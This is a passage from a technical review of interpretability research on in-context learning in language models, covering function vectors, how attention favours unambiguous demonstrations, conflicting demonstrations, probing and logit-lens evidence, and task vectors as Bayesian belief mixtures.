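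v(p) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each weight applies to a position in the prompt, and the same set of weights has to fit a whole batch of prompts, which makes the test much harder to pass. An attention head's output is always a weighted sum of what it copies from earlier tokens, so a good fit would show little if every prompt could have its own weights. But attention weights depend on everything in the prompt, so a single fixed set may not fit every prompt.

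For prompts with three or five demonstrations, the reconstructed vectors closely matched the actual ones, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 and a mean R² (the share of variation that the fit accounts for) of at least 0.875. Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that injecting the reconstructed vectors into prompts without demonstrations recovers at least 97% of the accuracy that the actual vectors give. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models, cosine similarities were 0.85 to 0.97 and the reconstructed vectors recovered at least 82% of the accuracy.

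These numbers are less impressive next to the right baseline. When the team tried to reconstruct each prompt's vector from the demonstrations of other prompts for the same task, the cosine was still often around 0.80 to 0.85, and R² around 0.70 to 0.80. So most of a function vector is common to all prompts for a task, and only the remaining gap shows that this prompt's own demonstrations add up. The common part may include the rule, but it may also include the prompt's format and the type of output. (Scrambling the coordinates of the demonstration vectors brought the cosine close to zero, so the fit does depend on their directions.)

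Arithmetic prompts provide independent evidence that each demonstration contributes separately to the function vector. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models demonstrations of adding a constant, such as "5 → 8, 21 → 24". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a function vector built from 3 of the 1,024 heads reached 79% accuracy, compared with 87% for ordinary prompting. The team then mixed demonstrations with different constants in one prompt and examined the signal a head extracts from each output token. Each demonstration's signal matched its own constant, even though the other demonstrations contradicted it.

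In prompts with a single constant, the signals from different demonstrations were mostly negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as later demonstrations correcting errors in earlier ones. If they are right, the contributions add up but are not independent. Both findings also fit Dong and colleagues' proposal that a task vector acts like a blend of the demonstrations.

### Attention moves to the clear demonstrations

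A weighted sum can favour one rule over another by changing its weights. To see whether it does, Wang and colleagues built five tasks in which roughly two demonstrations out of three are ambiguous. Besides the past-tense and French tasks, there are three others:

- **Chinese characters.** The task is to convert simplified characters into traditional ones. "卫 → 衛" is clear, but "堂 → 堂" also fits copying, because this character is the same in both systems.
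- **English to Japanese.** "Onion → 玉ねぎ" is clear, but "university → 大学" would also be a correct translation into Chinese.
- **Capitalisation.** "Indigo → Indigo" is clear if the input is in lower case, but "Jupiter → Jupiter" also fits copying.

Copying is therefore the competing rule in every task except the Japanese one. Because models tend to attend more to recent demonstrations, the team tested two arrangements of clear and ambiguous demonstrations for each task and prompt length.

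In isolated runs, demonstrations cannot attend to one another, but the last token can still attend to all of them. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the function-vector heads of Gemma-2 2B gave the clear ones 32% of their attention in isolated runs and 61% in ordinary runs. The position-by-position values on the slides imply that a clear demonstration received about 1.4 times as much attention as an ambiguous one in isolated runs and about four times as much in ordinary runs.

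The fitted weights wᵢ shift in the same direction. These are the values for past-tense prompts with five demonstrations in the same model:

| Position | Demonstration | Weight, isolated | Weight, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | clear | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 | ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | clear | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | ambiguous | 0.35 | −0.01 |

When demonstrations are processed in isolation, the last one has the largest weight because it is the most recent, but in an ordinary run it contributes almost nothing. This effect occurs only in ambiguous prompts. When all demonstrations are clear, contextualisation tends to spread attention more evenly, especially in longer prompts.

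The strength of the effect varies between tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, contextualisation lowered the score for ten demonstrations from 0.98 to 0.88 in the past-tense task, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 in the Japanese task. The Japanese task is the only one where the competing rule isn't copying, so the heads may partly be attending less to demonstrations whose output repeats the input, whatever the rules are. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the fitted weights moved towards the clear demonstrations in the Japanese task too.

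Attention weights also don't reliably show which demonstration matters unless one knows which heads to examine. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard interpretability methods, including attention weights, could identify the one unambiguous demonstration in a prompt. For example, "aa → aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling, while "vvv → vvvvv" fits only adding two. No method identified the unambiguous demonstration reliably across tasks and models. Wang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by measuring only the function-vector heads and testing their interpretation with interventions.

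### Is it the routing or the content?

These interventions rely on how an attention head works. The head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match better. It then copies a value vector from each of them:

output = Σ αₜ valueₜ, where the weights αₜ come from a softmax over query · keyₜ

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Query and key vectors determine the routing, or how much the head takes from each token, and value vectors supply the content. The head computes the query vector, which is different from the query at the end of the prompt.

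In the key-swapping test, Wang and colleagues held the last token's query vector fixed in isolated runs and changed only the keys. When they gave ambiguous demonstrations the keys of clear ones from other prompts, the heads no longer attended more to the clear demonstrations, and their attention again favoured certain positions. Giving clear demonstrations the keys of ambiguous ones had a similar effect. The extra attention to clear demonstrations therefore depends on the keys, and part of it exists before demonstrations exchange information.

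To find out how much routing and content each contribute, the team took them separately from isolated runs (0) or ordinary runs (1). Let F(r, c) be the accuracy that the resulting function vector gives when injected, with r for routing and c for content. The total gain from contextualisation is F(1,1) − F(0,0). A Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, credits each factor with its average effect over both orders in which one could add them:

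φ(routing) = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

φ(content) = ½ [F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

Suppose accuracy is 30% with neither contextualised routing nor contextualised content, 50% with routing only, 35% with content only and 60% with both. Adding routing raises accuracy by 20 percentage points without content and 25 with it, so its average contribution is 22.5 points. Adding content raises accuracy by 5 points without routing and 10 with it, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the total gain of 30 points.

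The team ran this comparison on ambiguous prompts for 180 combinations of model, task, prompt length and arrangement. Routing contributed at least 5 percentage points in 146 of them and content in 56, but content did so without routing in only 3. In 31 combinations, neither reached 5 points. Contextualised content sometimes made the vector worse. These results fill the gap left by Bakalova and colleagues' experiment by showing that clear demonstrations override ambiguous ones mainly because the heads take more from them.

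Wang and colleagues tested whether the last token's preference for clear demonstrations comes from the demonstrations or the query. They computed the last token's query vector from altered prompts and put it back into the original run. In an example on their slides, replacing the demonstrations with ones from an unrelated task lowered the function vector's accuracy from 52% to 19%, while replacing the query lowered it only to 39%. Changing the demonstrations mainly moved attention from clear to ambiguous ones, while changing the query mainly reduced total attention to the demonstrations.

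The exception was capitalisation, where replacing the query did more damage than replacing the demonstrations and disrupted the preference for clear demonstrations more. This is probably because a lower-case query such as "indigo" resembles the inputs of the clear demonstrations, whereas "Jupiter" resembles those of the ambiguous ones. The exception is also evidence against the objection that replacing the demonstrations does more damage in the main result just because it changes more words.

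This matters for predicting the model's choice of rule before it receives a disagreement query. In the past-tense task, a vector extracted from a prompt ending in "hit →" may help considerably in predicting the model's answer to "buy →", because the demonstrations largely determine the routing. In the capitalisation task, a different query could produce a different vector from the same demonstrations.

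The last token may attend to the clear demonstrations without already representing the past tense. In an exploratory experiment, the team computed the last token's query vector from prompts whose demonstrations only copied, such as "buy → buy", and inserted it into the original past-tense run. In most tasks, the resulting function vectors worked about as well as before. A fairly generic query vector is apparently enough to find the clear demonstrations, and the rule has to come from the content that the heads copy from them.

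### What does "put → put" contribute?

These experiments explain least about what each demonstration's vector contains. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt's function vector as roughly a weighted sum of demonstration vectors, but their formula doesn't specify whether the vector for "put → put" encodes copying, the past tense or both. This hardly matters in their prompts, which always include clear demonstrations that dominate the sum. A fully ambiguous prompt has no clearer demonstrations for the model to attend to, so the outcome depends entirely on what the ambiguous vectors contain.

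Hu and colleagues could read the content of a single demonstration because they had a reference vector for each constant. A similar test would compare the vector for "put → put" with reference vectors for copying and the past tense, or inject it into "buy →" and measure the probabilities of "buy" and "bought". To show what "put → put" contributes by itself, the vector would have to come from a run that isolates it from the other demonstrations. In an ordinary run, the vector may already include information from an earlier "buy → bought".

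Wang and colleagues extracted vectors from fully ambiguous prompts, but only as reference points for a geometric comparison. Averaged over many prompts, these vectors usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6, and often above 0.8, with those from fully unambiguous prompts. This doesn't establish that the ambiguous prompts encode the past tense, because the team didn't compare their vectors with vectors for copying. Those might be just as similar, since Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors from prompts with the same type of format can closely resemble each other even across concepts.

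Some indirect evidence suggests that ambiguous demonstrations favour copying. In one of their replacement experiments, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the last token received from the clear demonstrations with activations from fully ambiguous prompts. The last token then received only ambiguous information from all ten demonstrations, and accuracy on the past tense fell from 90% to 2%. This comes close to testing a fully ambiguous prompt, and it suggests that demonstrations like "put → put" are almost never enough to make the past tense the model's top answer.

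A more direct test, in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses attention heads whose outputs translate into words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. These lexical task heads differ from function-vector heads, and most of them respond to both instructions and demonstrations. In one experiment, every demonstration fit two rules. For example, "[2,5] → 2" and "[4,3] → 4" fit both choosing the first number and choosing the even number. The model never gave the even-number answer, although it reached 94% accuracy with clear demonstrations of that rule. The ambiguous prompts activated the even-number heads more weakly than the clear ones did, and also activated heads for the competing task.

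By contrast, a theoretical result in Wang and colleagues' paper predicts a mixture. They analyse a model with one attention head that has to identify one of two equally likely rules, A and B, whose outputs are always 1 or −1. If training finds the best solution under their assumptions, and that solution beats chance, it has three properties:

- Clear demonstrations of A and B produce opposite vectors.
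- When a prompt contains both clear and ambiguous demonstrations, the ambiguous ones receive no attention.
- When every demonstration is ambiguous, the model answers a disagreement query with 0, halfway between the two rules' answers.

The last property follows from training the model to minimise squared error. If A and B are equally likely and their answers are 1 and −1, the best guess is the average, 0. An ambiguous demonstration therefore can't produce the vector of either rule, since that would lead to an answer of 1 or −1. If A had a prior weight of 60% and gave the answer 1, the best guess would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

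Real models only partly match this. In the ten-demonstration example, the ambiguous demonstrations still received about a third of the heads' attention. The near-total absence of past-tense and even-number answers doesn't rule out a mixture, because accuracy counts only the top answer and a 60–40 split in favour of the competing rule would produce the same result.

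## Do demonstrations of two different rules leave both in the activations?

Researchers can check whether a model is divided between two rules by comparing the probabilities it gives to each rule's answer. Xiong and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this kind on conflicting prompts, in which each rule has its own demonstrations. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B on four sets of tasks, with 100 prompts per set. Each prompt contained 20 demonstrations of every task in the set, in random order.

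| Input | Tasks demonstrated in the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Two numbers to add | Sum in digits, in English, in French, in Spanish |
| A country | Capital, continent, name in uppercase |
| A pair of numbers | Copy the first, copy the second, add them |
| A word | First or last letter, each in lower or upper case |

In every set, each model gave a non-negligible median probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. On one prompt ending in "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%.

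Every task had the same number of demonstrations, but the models' output probabilities favoured some tasks over others. In the addition set, Llama favoured digits and Qwen favoured English words, while GPT-3.5 favoured no task strongly. In the country set, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured capital cities. All three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word, whether upper or lower case. Output probabilities alone can't show whether the models put little weight on the last-letter rules or inferred them but couldn't carry them out.

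*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) distinguishes the share of demonstrations that are altered from the weight the model gives them. The same distinction applies to rules. If demonstration i has weight wᵢ and the weights sum to 1, a rule's effective share is the sum of wᵢ over its demonstrations. This equals the rule's share of the prompt only if the model weights all demonstrations equally.

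The models might have learned to give mixed answers from mixed lists in their training data. To test whether such data is necessary, Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters to return the character at a certain position in an eight-character string. Every training prompt demonstrated only one position. They then gave it prompts that mixed demonstrations for the second and sixth characters. When half the demonstrations were of each kind, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%, and the probabilities shifted accordingly at other ratios. A model trained to add a constant from 0 to 9 behaved similarly on prompts that mixed adding 2 with adding 6.

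So a model can produce mixed output without being trained on mixed prompts. These models had only eight or ten tasks to learn, however, and the number of tasks may matter. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats that number as the central variable in its own small models, because a model can memorise a few tasks but needs a more general strategy for many.

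### Averaging two task vectors

Xiong and colleagues then looked for the mixture inside Llama 3 8B. They used the three number-pair tasks and a second set in which the model translates two-digit numbers into French, German or Italian. They plotted the task vectors on two axes chosen by linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the directions in which groups of points differ most. Vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between those tasks' vectors, and vectors from an equal mix of all three lay near the centre.

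This looks like a mixture, but the plot shows only two of the thousands of dimensions, and a prompt that demonstrates both rules could differ from the single-rule prompts in the others. Each task vector in the paper is also an average over 100 prompts, so it can fall between the vectors for the two rules even if no single prompt produced a mixture.

A more direct test is to build the mixture by hand. The team took the vectors for two tasks and computed their weighted average, known as a convex combination:

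V(λ) = λ · V₁ + (1 − λ) · V₂, with λ between 0 and 1

Xiong and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token of a query without demonstrations with the averaged vector V(λ). They did this for 100 queries at each value of λ and compared the output with that of real prompts in which a share λ of the demonstrations came from the first task. The averaged vectors produced mixed output, but they gave more probability to irrelevant answers than the real prompts did, especially in translation, where the two correct answers were still usually the top two. The output probabilities also changed less linearly with λ than they did with real prompts. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging is enough to produce mixed output but doesn't fully explain it.

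Some of the irrelevant answers may come from injection rather than averaging. Hendel and colleagues had already found that injecting the vector for a single translation task recovers only part of the accuracy of ordinary prompting.

The bend in the response is more informative. Suppose the later layers pass the injected vector on linearly, so that the difference between the two answers' scores changes in a straight line with λ. The output layer converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so the probabilities follow a curve. If the odds for the first task are 100 to 1 at λ = 1 and 1 to 100 at λ = 0, they are 10 to 1 at λ = 0.75, which gives the first task 91% rather than 75%. Real prompts give a straighter line, so the model probably isn't just averaging two vectors and passing the result on, unless its later layers correct for the bend.

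In later theoretical work, Wang and colleagues suggest that mixed output could arise because demonstrations make roughly additive contributions to the function vector, though they offer this only as a plausible mechanism.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks at once using a different mechanism. Separate attention heads carry out every task in parallel on each demonstration. The model checks which task's result matches the demonstrated output, counts each task's matches at the last token, and uses the counts to weight the tasks' answers to the query. It therefore holds both the counts and the finished answers. The proof shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that training produces such a model.

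### One wrong demonstration among correct ones

In Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, no task had a majority, so there was no single right answer. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which one demonstration contradicts all the others. They tested two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and two Llama models (3.2 3B and 3.1 8B) on two tasks. In operator induction, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times:

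8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5, 9 ? 4 = 13, 6 ? 3 =

In one task, three demonstrations fit addition and one fits subtraction, so the majority answer is 9. In the other, invented words stand for colours and objects, and one demonstration gives the wrong colour.

The models need demonstrations to do well on either task. Without any, they solved 32–42% of the operator problems, close to the one in three expected from guessing the operator, and 3–8% of the word problems. With four correct demonstrations, they solved 83–99% of the operator problems and 82–99% of the word problems.

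Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 on operator induction. Accuracy fell even when the prompt contained seven correct demonstrations and only one wrong one. The size of the drop also depended on the wrong demonstration's position in the prompt, although each demonstration is equally good evidence.

On operator induction, when the wrong demonstration turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer usually followed that demonstration's operator. This happened in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Picking at random between the two wrong operators would give about 50%.

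This is good evidence that the minority rule can take over, because the model can't get 3 for "6 ? 3" by copying the 5 from "7 ? 2 = 5". It has to apply subtraction to new numbers. But a model that switches completely from addition to subtraction has replaced one rule with the other, not mixed them. The prompts also told the models to think step by step before answering, so they may have picked an operator in the text they wrote.

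### Both rules in the middle layers?

Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe for each operator at every layer of the models. With four correct demonstrations, only the probe for the correct operator gave high confidence. With one wrong demonstration, confidence in that demonstration's operator rose well above the baseline, and confidence in the correct operator also stayed above it. Both rules became readable mainly in the early to middle layers, roughly layers 5 to 20, and confidence changed less after that.

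The logit lens gave a different picture. The team changed the last line of the prompt to ask which operation the question mark represents, so that the lens could look for the operators' names. These are the probabilities at some of the 15 late layers they show:

| Layer, counted from the last one shown | Correct operator, no wrong demonstration | Correct operator, one wrong demonstration | Wrong operator, one wrong demonstration |
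|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10th | 8.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 5th | 62.4% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| 3rd | 23.0% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Last | 53.2% | 39.3% | 22.1% |

Without a wrong demonstration, the wrong operator stayed at 0.0% throughout. With one, it received 36% of the probability that the last layer gave to the two operators, although only a quarter of the demonstrations supported it.

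Jiao and colleagues infer that the models first encode both rules and then resolve the conflict in late layers, sometimes wrongly. Other work on bad demonstrations found a similar sequence. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) corrupted demonstrations and found that the heads that mattered were concentrated in layers 17 to 40. Their attention went mostly to the demonstrations before about layer 38 and shifted to the query and the end of the prompt after about layer 40. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found that correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar predictions in early layers. The predictions diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which incorrect demonstrations progressively lowered accuracy.

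The operator's name becomes readable in the logit lens only in late layers, but this is weak evidence that the models selected the operator late, because the lens can fail to decode function vectors that steer a model successfully. The models may have favoured one operator well before its name became readable.

### Which heads carry the wrong rule?

Jiao and colleagues identified a set of attention heads for each phase. Their "vulnerability heads" attend heavily to one position in the prompt and change their output a lot when the demonstration there is corrupted. A head's score is the product of these two measures, and high scores are concentrated in early to middle layers. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, are those whose direct contribution to the output shifts most from the correct operator to the wrong one.

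The team then disabled the 5, 8 or 10 highest-scoring heads of each type during operator induction with a wrong demonstration. The table shows the best of the three results as a relative gain in accuracy. For example, a rise from 50% to 55% would be a 10% gain.

| Model | Vulnerability heads disabled | Susceptible heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
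| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

Disabling random heads lowered accuracy by 0.4–4.9%, so the selected heads do contribute to the errors that the wrong demonstration causes. But disabling the selected heads raised accuracy by more than 10% in only two of the eight combinations. The gains were smallest in Qwen3-4B, where 81% of the flipped answers had followed the wrong operator. Either this model had little accuracy to recover, or most of the wrong demonstration's influence reaches the answer through other heads.

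The two types of heads also seem to work together. Disabling vulnerability heads in Qwen3-4B made the top susceptible heads favour the wrong operator less. Susceptible heads may be fairly general, since 10 of the top 20 in that model were the same for both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads.

None of this shows that these heads are specialized for handling errors, or even rules. Corrupting "7 ? 2 = 9" changes the 9 to a 5, so a head that merely copied the number would also change its output, which would count towards its vulnerability score. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies addition with every sum off by one, where the apparent error is the rule the model has to learn. Heads that help with such prompts also help with ciphers and with addition in base 8, so disabling heads that respond to false demonstrations to make a model more truthful could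 damage useful abilities.

### A probe may be reading the prompt

The claim that both rules are present as rules depends heavily on what the probes detect. Jiao and colleagues trained each probe to detect whether its target rule was present in the demonstrations. For each operator they used 300 positive prompts, in which one, two, three or all four demonstrations followed the rule, and 300 negative prompts, in which none did. A prompt with three additions and one subtraction is therefore a positive example for both the addition and subtraction probes, so both are trained to respond to it.

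A simple program could also answer that question by checking the arithmetic of each demonstration, without predicting an answer to "6 ? 3". The model's activations might likewise record that one of the examples was a subtraction, even if the model treats that example as a mistake.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) discusses this problem for probes meant to detect options a model has considered but not chosen. All the information in a model's activations ultimately comes from its input, so a probe might reconstruct the unchosen option from traces of the prompt. Sion therefore compares probes with baselines that use only the text and the model's choice. In one experiment, such a baseline correctly identified the unchosen path in both members of 19.5% of matched pairs, compared with 2.0% for the probe. A later experiment used pairs of prompts with identical model choices and identical vectors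 for the candidate options, so neither could reveal the answer. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. A text-only baseline would score 100% on Jiao and colleagues' probe question, so high probe confidence can't show that the model has done anything with the minority rule.

Models retain information that has little effect on their answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned a word to each of two keys, followed by hundreds of filler tokens and a question about the first key. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, using only trials in which the model had named a wrong candidate. With 256 filler tokens, the probe recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. A probe could likewise find subtraction in a model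 that would only ever have answered by addition.

Removing the information is a better test of whether the model uses it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this for linguistic properties. They erased from the activations whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property and measured how the model's behaviour changed. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. In operator induction, the same experiment would erase the direction for subtraction and check whether the model answers "6 ? 3" with 3 less often. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that probes can't show when a model uses information, so they turned to the logit lens.

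The lens comes closer to measuring what the model uses, since it shows the wrong operator gaining probability as an answer. But the changed prompt asks what the question mark represents, while the accuracy tests ask for the result of a calculation and allow written reasoning first. A model could be unsure how to name the symbol after seeing contradictory examples and still add the numbers every time. If the reported probabilities are averages over prompts, they could also come from a model that is sure of addition in some prompts and of subtraction in others.

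### Mixed answers without a mixed vector

Even if a model divides its probability on a single prompt, its activations need not contain a blend of two rules. Xiong and colleagues' construction computes the answers separately and combines them at the end. A model might also compare the query with individual demonstrations. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models demonstrations of two simple tasks, such as giving opposites and swapping items, and of both combined, followed by a query that called for the combination. The more demonstrations of the first task there were, the more often the models performed only that task. The paper suggests that a model may match the query to examples of any task, with a probability proportional to their number.

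If some attention heads match "take" to "buy → bought" and others match it to "go → go", the last token could receive partial support for both "took" and "take". The residual stream would then hold two partly formed answers, and injecting it into a run on "sing →" would not make the model split its probability between "sang" and "sing".

Several answers can also be active at once when there is no doubt about the task. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several right answers, such as a request for three cities in a country. In the final layers, attention raised the scores of all three answers, and the answer due next scored highest.

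### Conflict is not ambiguity

Even if a better experiment found a true blend of two rules in a single conflicting prompt, it would not show what happens in a fully ambiguous one. Neither copying nor the past tense fits all of the conflicting prompt "buy → bought, go → go, sing → sang, walk → walk", but a third hypothesis does: each output follows one of the two rules at random. Given the input "take", a model that had inferred this hypothesis with certainty should give "take" and "took" 50% each. After the ambiguous prompt "put → put, let → let, cut → cut", the same split would mean uncertainty about which single rule applies.

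One more demonstration would distinguish these cases. After 20 demonstrations of copying and 20 of the past tense, adding "buy → bought" should raise the share of the past tense only to 21 in 41, or about 51%. After any number of demonstrations with verbs like "put", the same demonstration should almost eliminate copying.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses an ambiguous prompt in which every demonstration is (0, 0) → 0. This fits all three of the tasks its model has to distinguish, including addition and subtraction, and only the instructions in the prompt favour one of them. Jiao and colleagues' "7 ? 2 = 5" fits subtraction alone, so a probe can succeed just by detecting that example. Without instructions, the (0, 0) → 0 prompt would not favour any of the three tasks. If a probe trained on clear demonstrations consistently classified that prompt as addition, the preference would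 have to come from the model or from a bias in the probe.

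## Do the proportions of a mixture behave like degrees of belief?

Suppose a model's activation after "put → put, let → let, cut → cut, hit →" lies 60% of the way from the past-tense vector to the copying vector. This could mean that the model gives copying a 60% chance of being the rule, or only that the prompt looks more like the prompts that produced the copying vector than those that produced the past-tense vector, regardless of how uncertain the model is about the rule.

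To tell these apart, we need to know the rule's posterior, which is its correct probability after updating on the demonstrations with Bayes' rule. Nobody can compute the posterior for English verbs, because nobody knows the prior weights that a language model learned from its training text. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on artificial data for which they can calculate the posterior exactly.

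### Beliefs that don't affect the next token

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used data from processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer sees only the symbols and keeps a probability for each hidden state. After each symbol x, the observer updates this list of probabilities, η:

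η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. In one of the team's processes, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal inside the triangle.

The team fitted a linear map from the transformer's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, even when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

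A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they are equal. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol. The distances between activations matched the distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). Similarly, copying and the past tense give the same answer after "hit →", but a model could still represent how likely each rule is. The team could read the beliefs only by combining all layers. Differences that don't affect the next token can disappear by the last layer, so it is a poor place to look for the rule behind an ambiguous prompt.

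### Task vectors as the corners of a triangle

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong apply this idea to rules, which stay fixed for a whole sequence. They trained small transformers on three kinds of data:

| Data | What a rule is | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | the probabilities of a die's six faces | a series of rolls |
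| Linear regression | six weights | inputs of six numbers, each followed by their weighted sum plus noise |
| Markov chains | a table giving the probability of each symbol after each other symbol | a series of symbols |

The main tests use three rules of each kind. The posterior is easy to compute. For example, if one die shows a six half the time and another shows a six a sixth of the time, every six triples the odds in favour of the first die.

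The paper defines the task vector of rule k as a limit:

θₖ = lim (E[hₜ | rule k] − μₜ) as t → ∞

Here hₜ is the residual stream at some layer after t tokens, E[hₜ | rule k] is its average over sequences that follow rule k, and μₜ is its average over all sequences. Subtracting μₜ removes what the rules share, such as the position in the sequence. The limit matters because a long sequence leaves little doubt about its rule, so θₖ is the vector for near-certainty about rule k. In practice, the team averaged over 1,024 sequences per rule at late positions.

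After a shorter sequence, several rules may still be plausible. The paper's hypothesis is that the activation is then a mixture:

hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν

The vector ν encodes the current token. The coefficients βₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so with three rules the sum Σ βₖθₖ is a point in a triangle with the task vectors at its corners. The strongest claim is that each βₖ approximately equals the posterior probability of rule k.

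In Xiong and colleagues' plot, a point between two corners could result from averaging over prompts. Yan and colleagues rule this out by fitting the coefficients to individual activations.

The equation fitted well in most layers. In a middle layer of the Markov-chain model, it accounted for 90% of the variation in the activations, and the coefficients predicted the posterior with an R² of 0.98 on held-out data. When the team replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length, the equation still accounted for 58% of the variation, presumably because the shared average and the current token explain much of it. But the coefficients then predicted the posterior with an R² of only 0.16, so agreement with the posterior is much better evidence than the quality of the fit.

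The fit was worse at early positions and in the last layers of some models. The early positions matter more for ambiguous prompts because several rules are still plausible there. Long sequences in these experiments almost always make clear which rule applies, so they don't include the equivalent of 20 demonstrations with verbs like "put".

### Setting the proportions by hand

The team also tested whether the model uses the coefficients. They replaced an activation's position in the triangle with a random one and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They then compared the model's prediction with a mixture of the three rules' predictions, in the proportions given by the new position. The intervention lowered the KL divergence between the two, which is zero when the distributions are identical, from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For linear regression, the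 typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

Controls on the Markov-chain model show that it matters which task vector is assigned to which rule. Swapping two of the vectors reduced the divergence only to 0.14, and reassigning all three reduced it only to 0.20, although the vectors spanned the same plane as before. Moving the activation to the corner given by the most likely rule's task vector left a divergence of 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the correct mixture. The model therefore responds to the proportions, but using the most likely rule alone already removes most of the divergence.

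Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, got a curved response when they averaged two task vectors in Llama 3 8B. A straight-line response requires later layers to correct for the output layer's exponential. Yan and colleagues prove that two additional transformer blocks could make this correction. The first looks up each rule's prediction for the current token and averages the predictions with weights βₖ. The second takes an approximate logarithm of that average, which cancels the exponential. The proof doesn't show that training produces this mechanism, so a pretrained model may lack it for the tasks Xiong and colleagues combined.

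### When the activations keep the whole history

Dice, regression and Markov chains all allow a compact summary of the evidence. For dice, a count of how often each face has come up is enough. The team designed its fourth data set to have no such summary. Each rule is a balanced string of 20 brackets, which appear in the model's input scattered among random symbols. The next bracket can depend on all the earlier ones.

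The number of brackets still open, the obvious summary, left 58–84% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full sequence of brackets left only about 3% unexplained. The model had kept the history instead of compressing it. Its activations therefore don't converge to one vector per rule, and the definition of a task vector no longer applies.

The method did work for Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on up to ten previous ones, as long as the analysis included all of those symbols. Demonstrations of a word rule should be an easier case than brackets, since their order carries no information about the rule. But order still affects real models, and the paper does not establish which kinds of natural text allow a compact summary.

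### Rules outside the training set

A model that only mixes known rules can't follow a new one exactly. It could instead estimate the new rule from the sequence itself. For a die, the best estimate under the paper's assumptions is

P(face a) = (nₐ + 1) / (t + 6)

where nₐ is the number of times face a has come up in t rolls. After 12 rolls with five sixes, the probability of another six would be 6/18, or one third. This calculation needs no memory of any particular die.

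A model's strategy depended on its training data. The team trained models on three common rules, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare rules, which shared the other 10%. Models trained on few rare rules predicted new sequences as if those sequences came from a mixture of the training rules, while models trained on many estimated the new rule directly. The number of rules did not cause this difference by itself, because when the team kept the amount of data per rare rule constant, the Markov-chain model still mixed known rules even with 256 rare ones.

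The two strategies rely on different parts of the residual stream. The team suppressed either the subspace spanned by the common rules' task vectors or a small set of directions outside it, and measured how much of its benefit from context the model lost.

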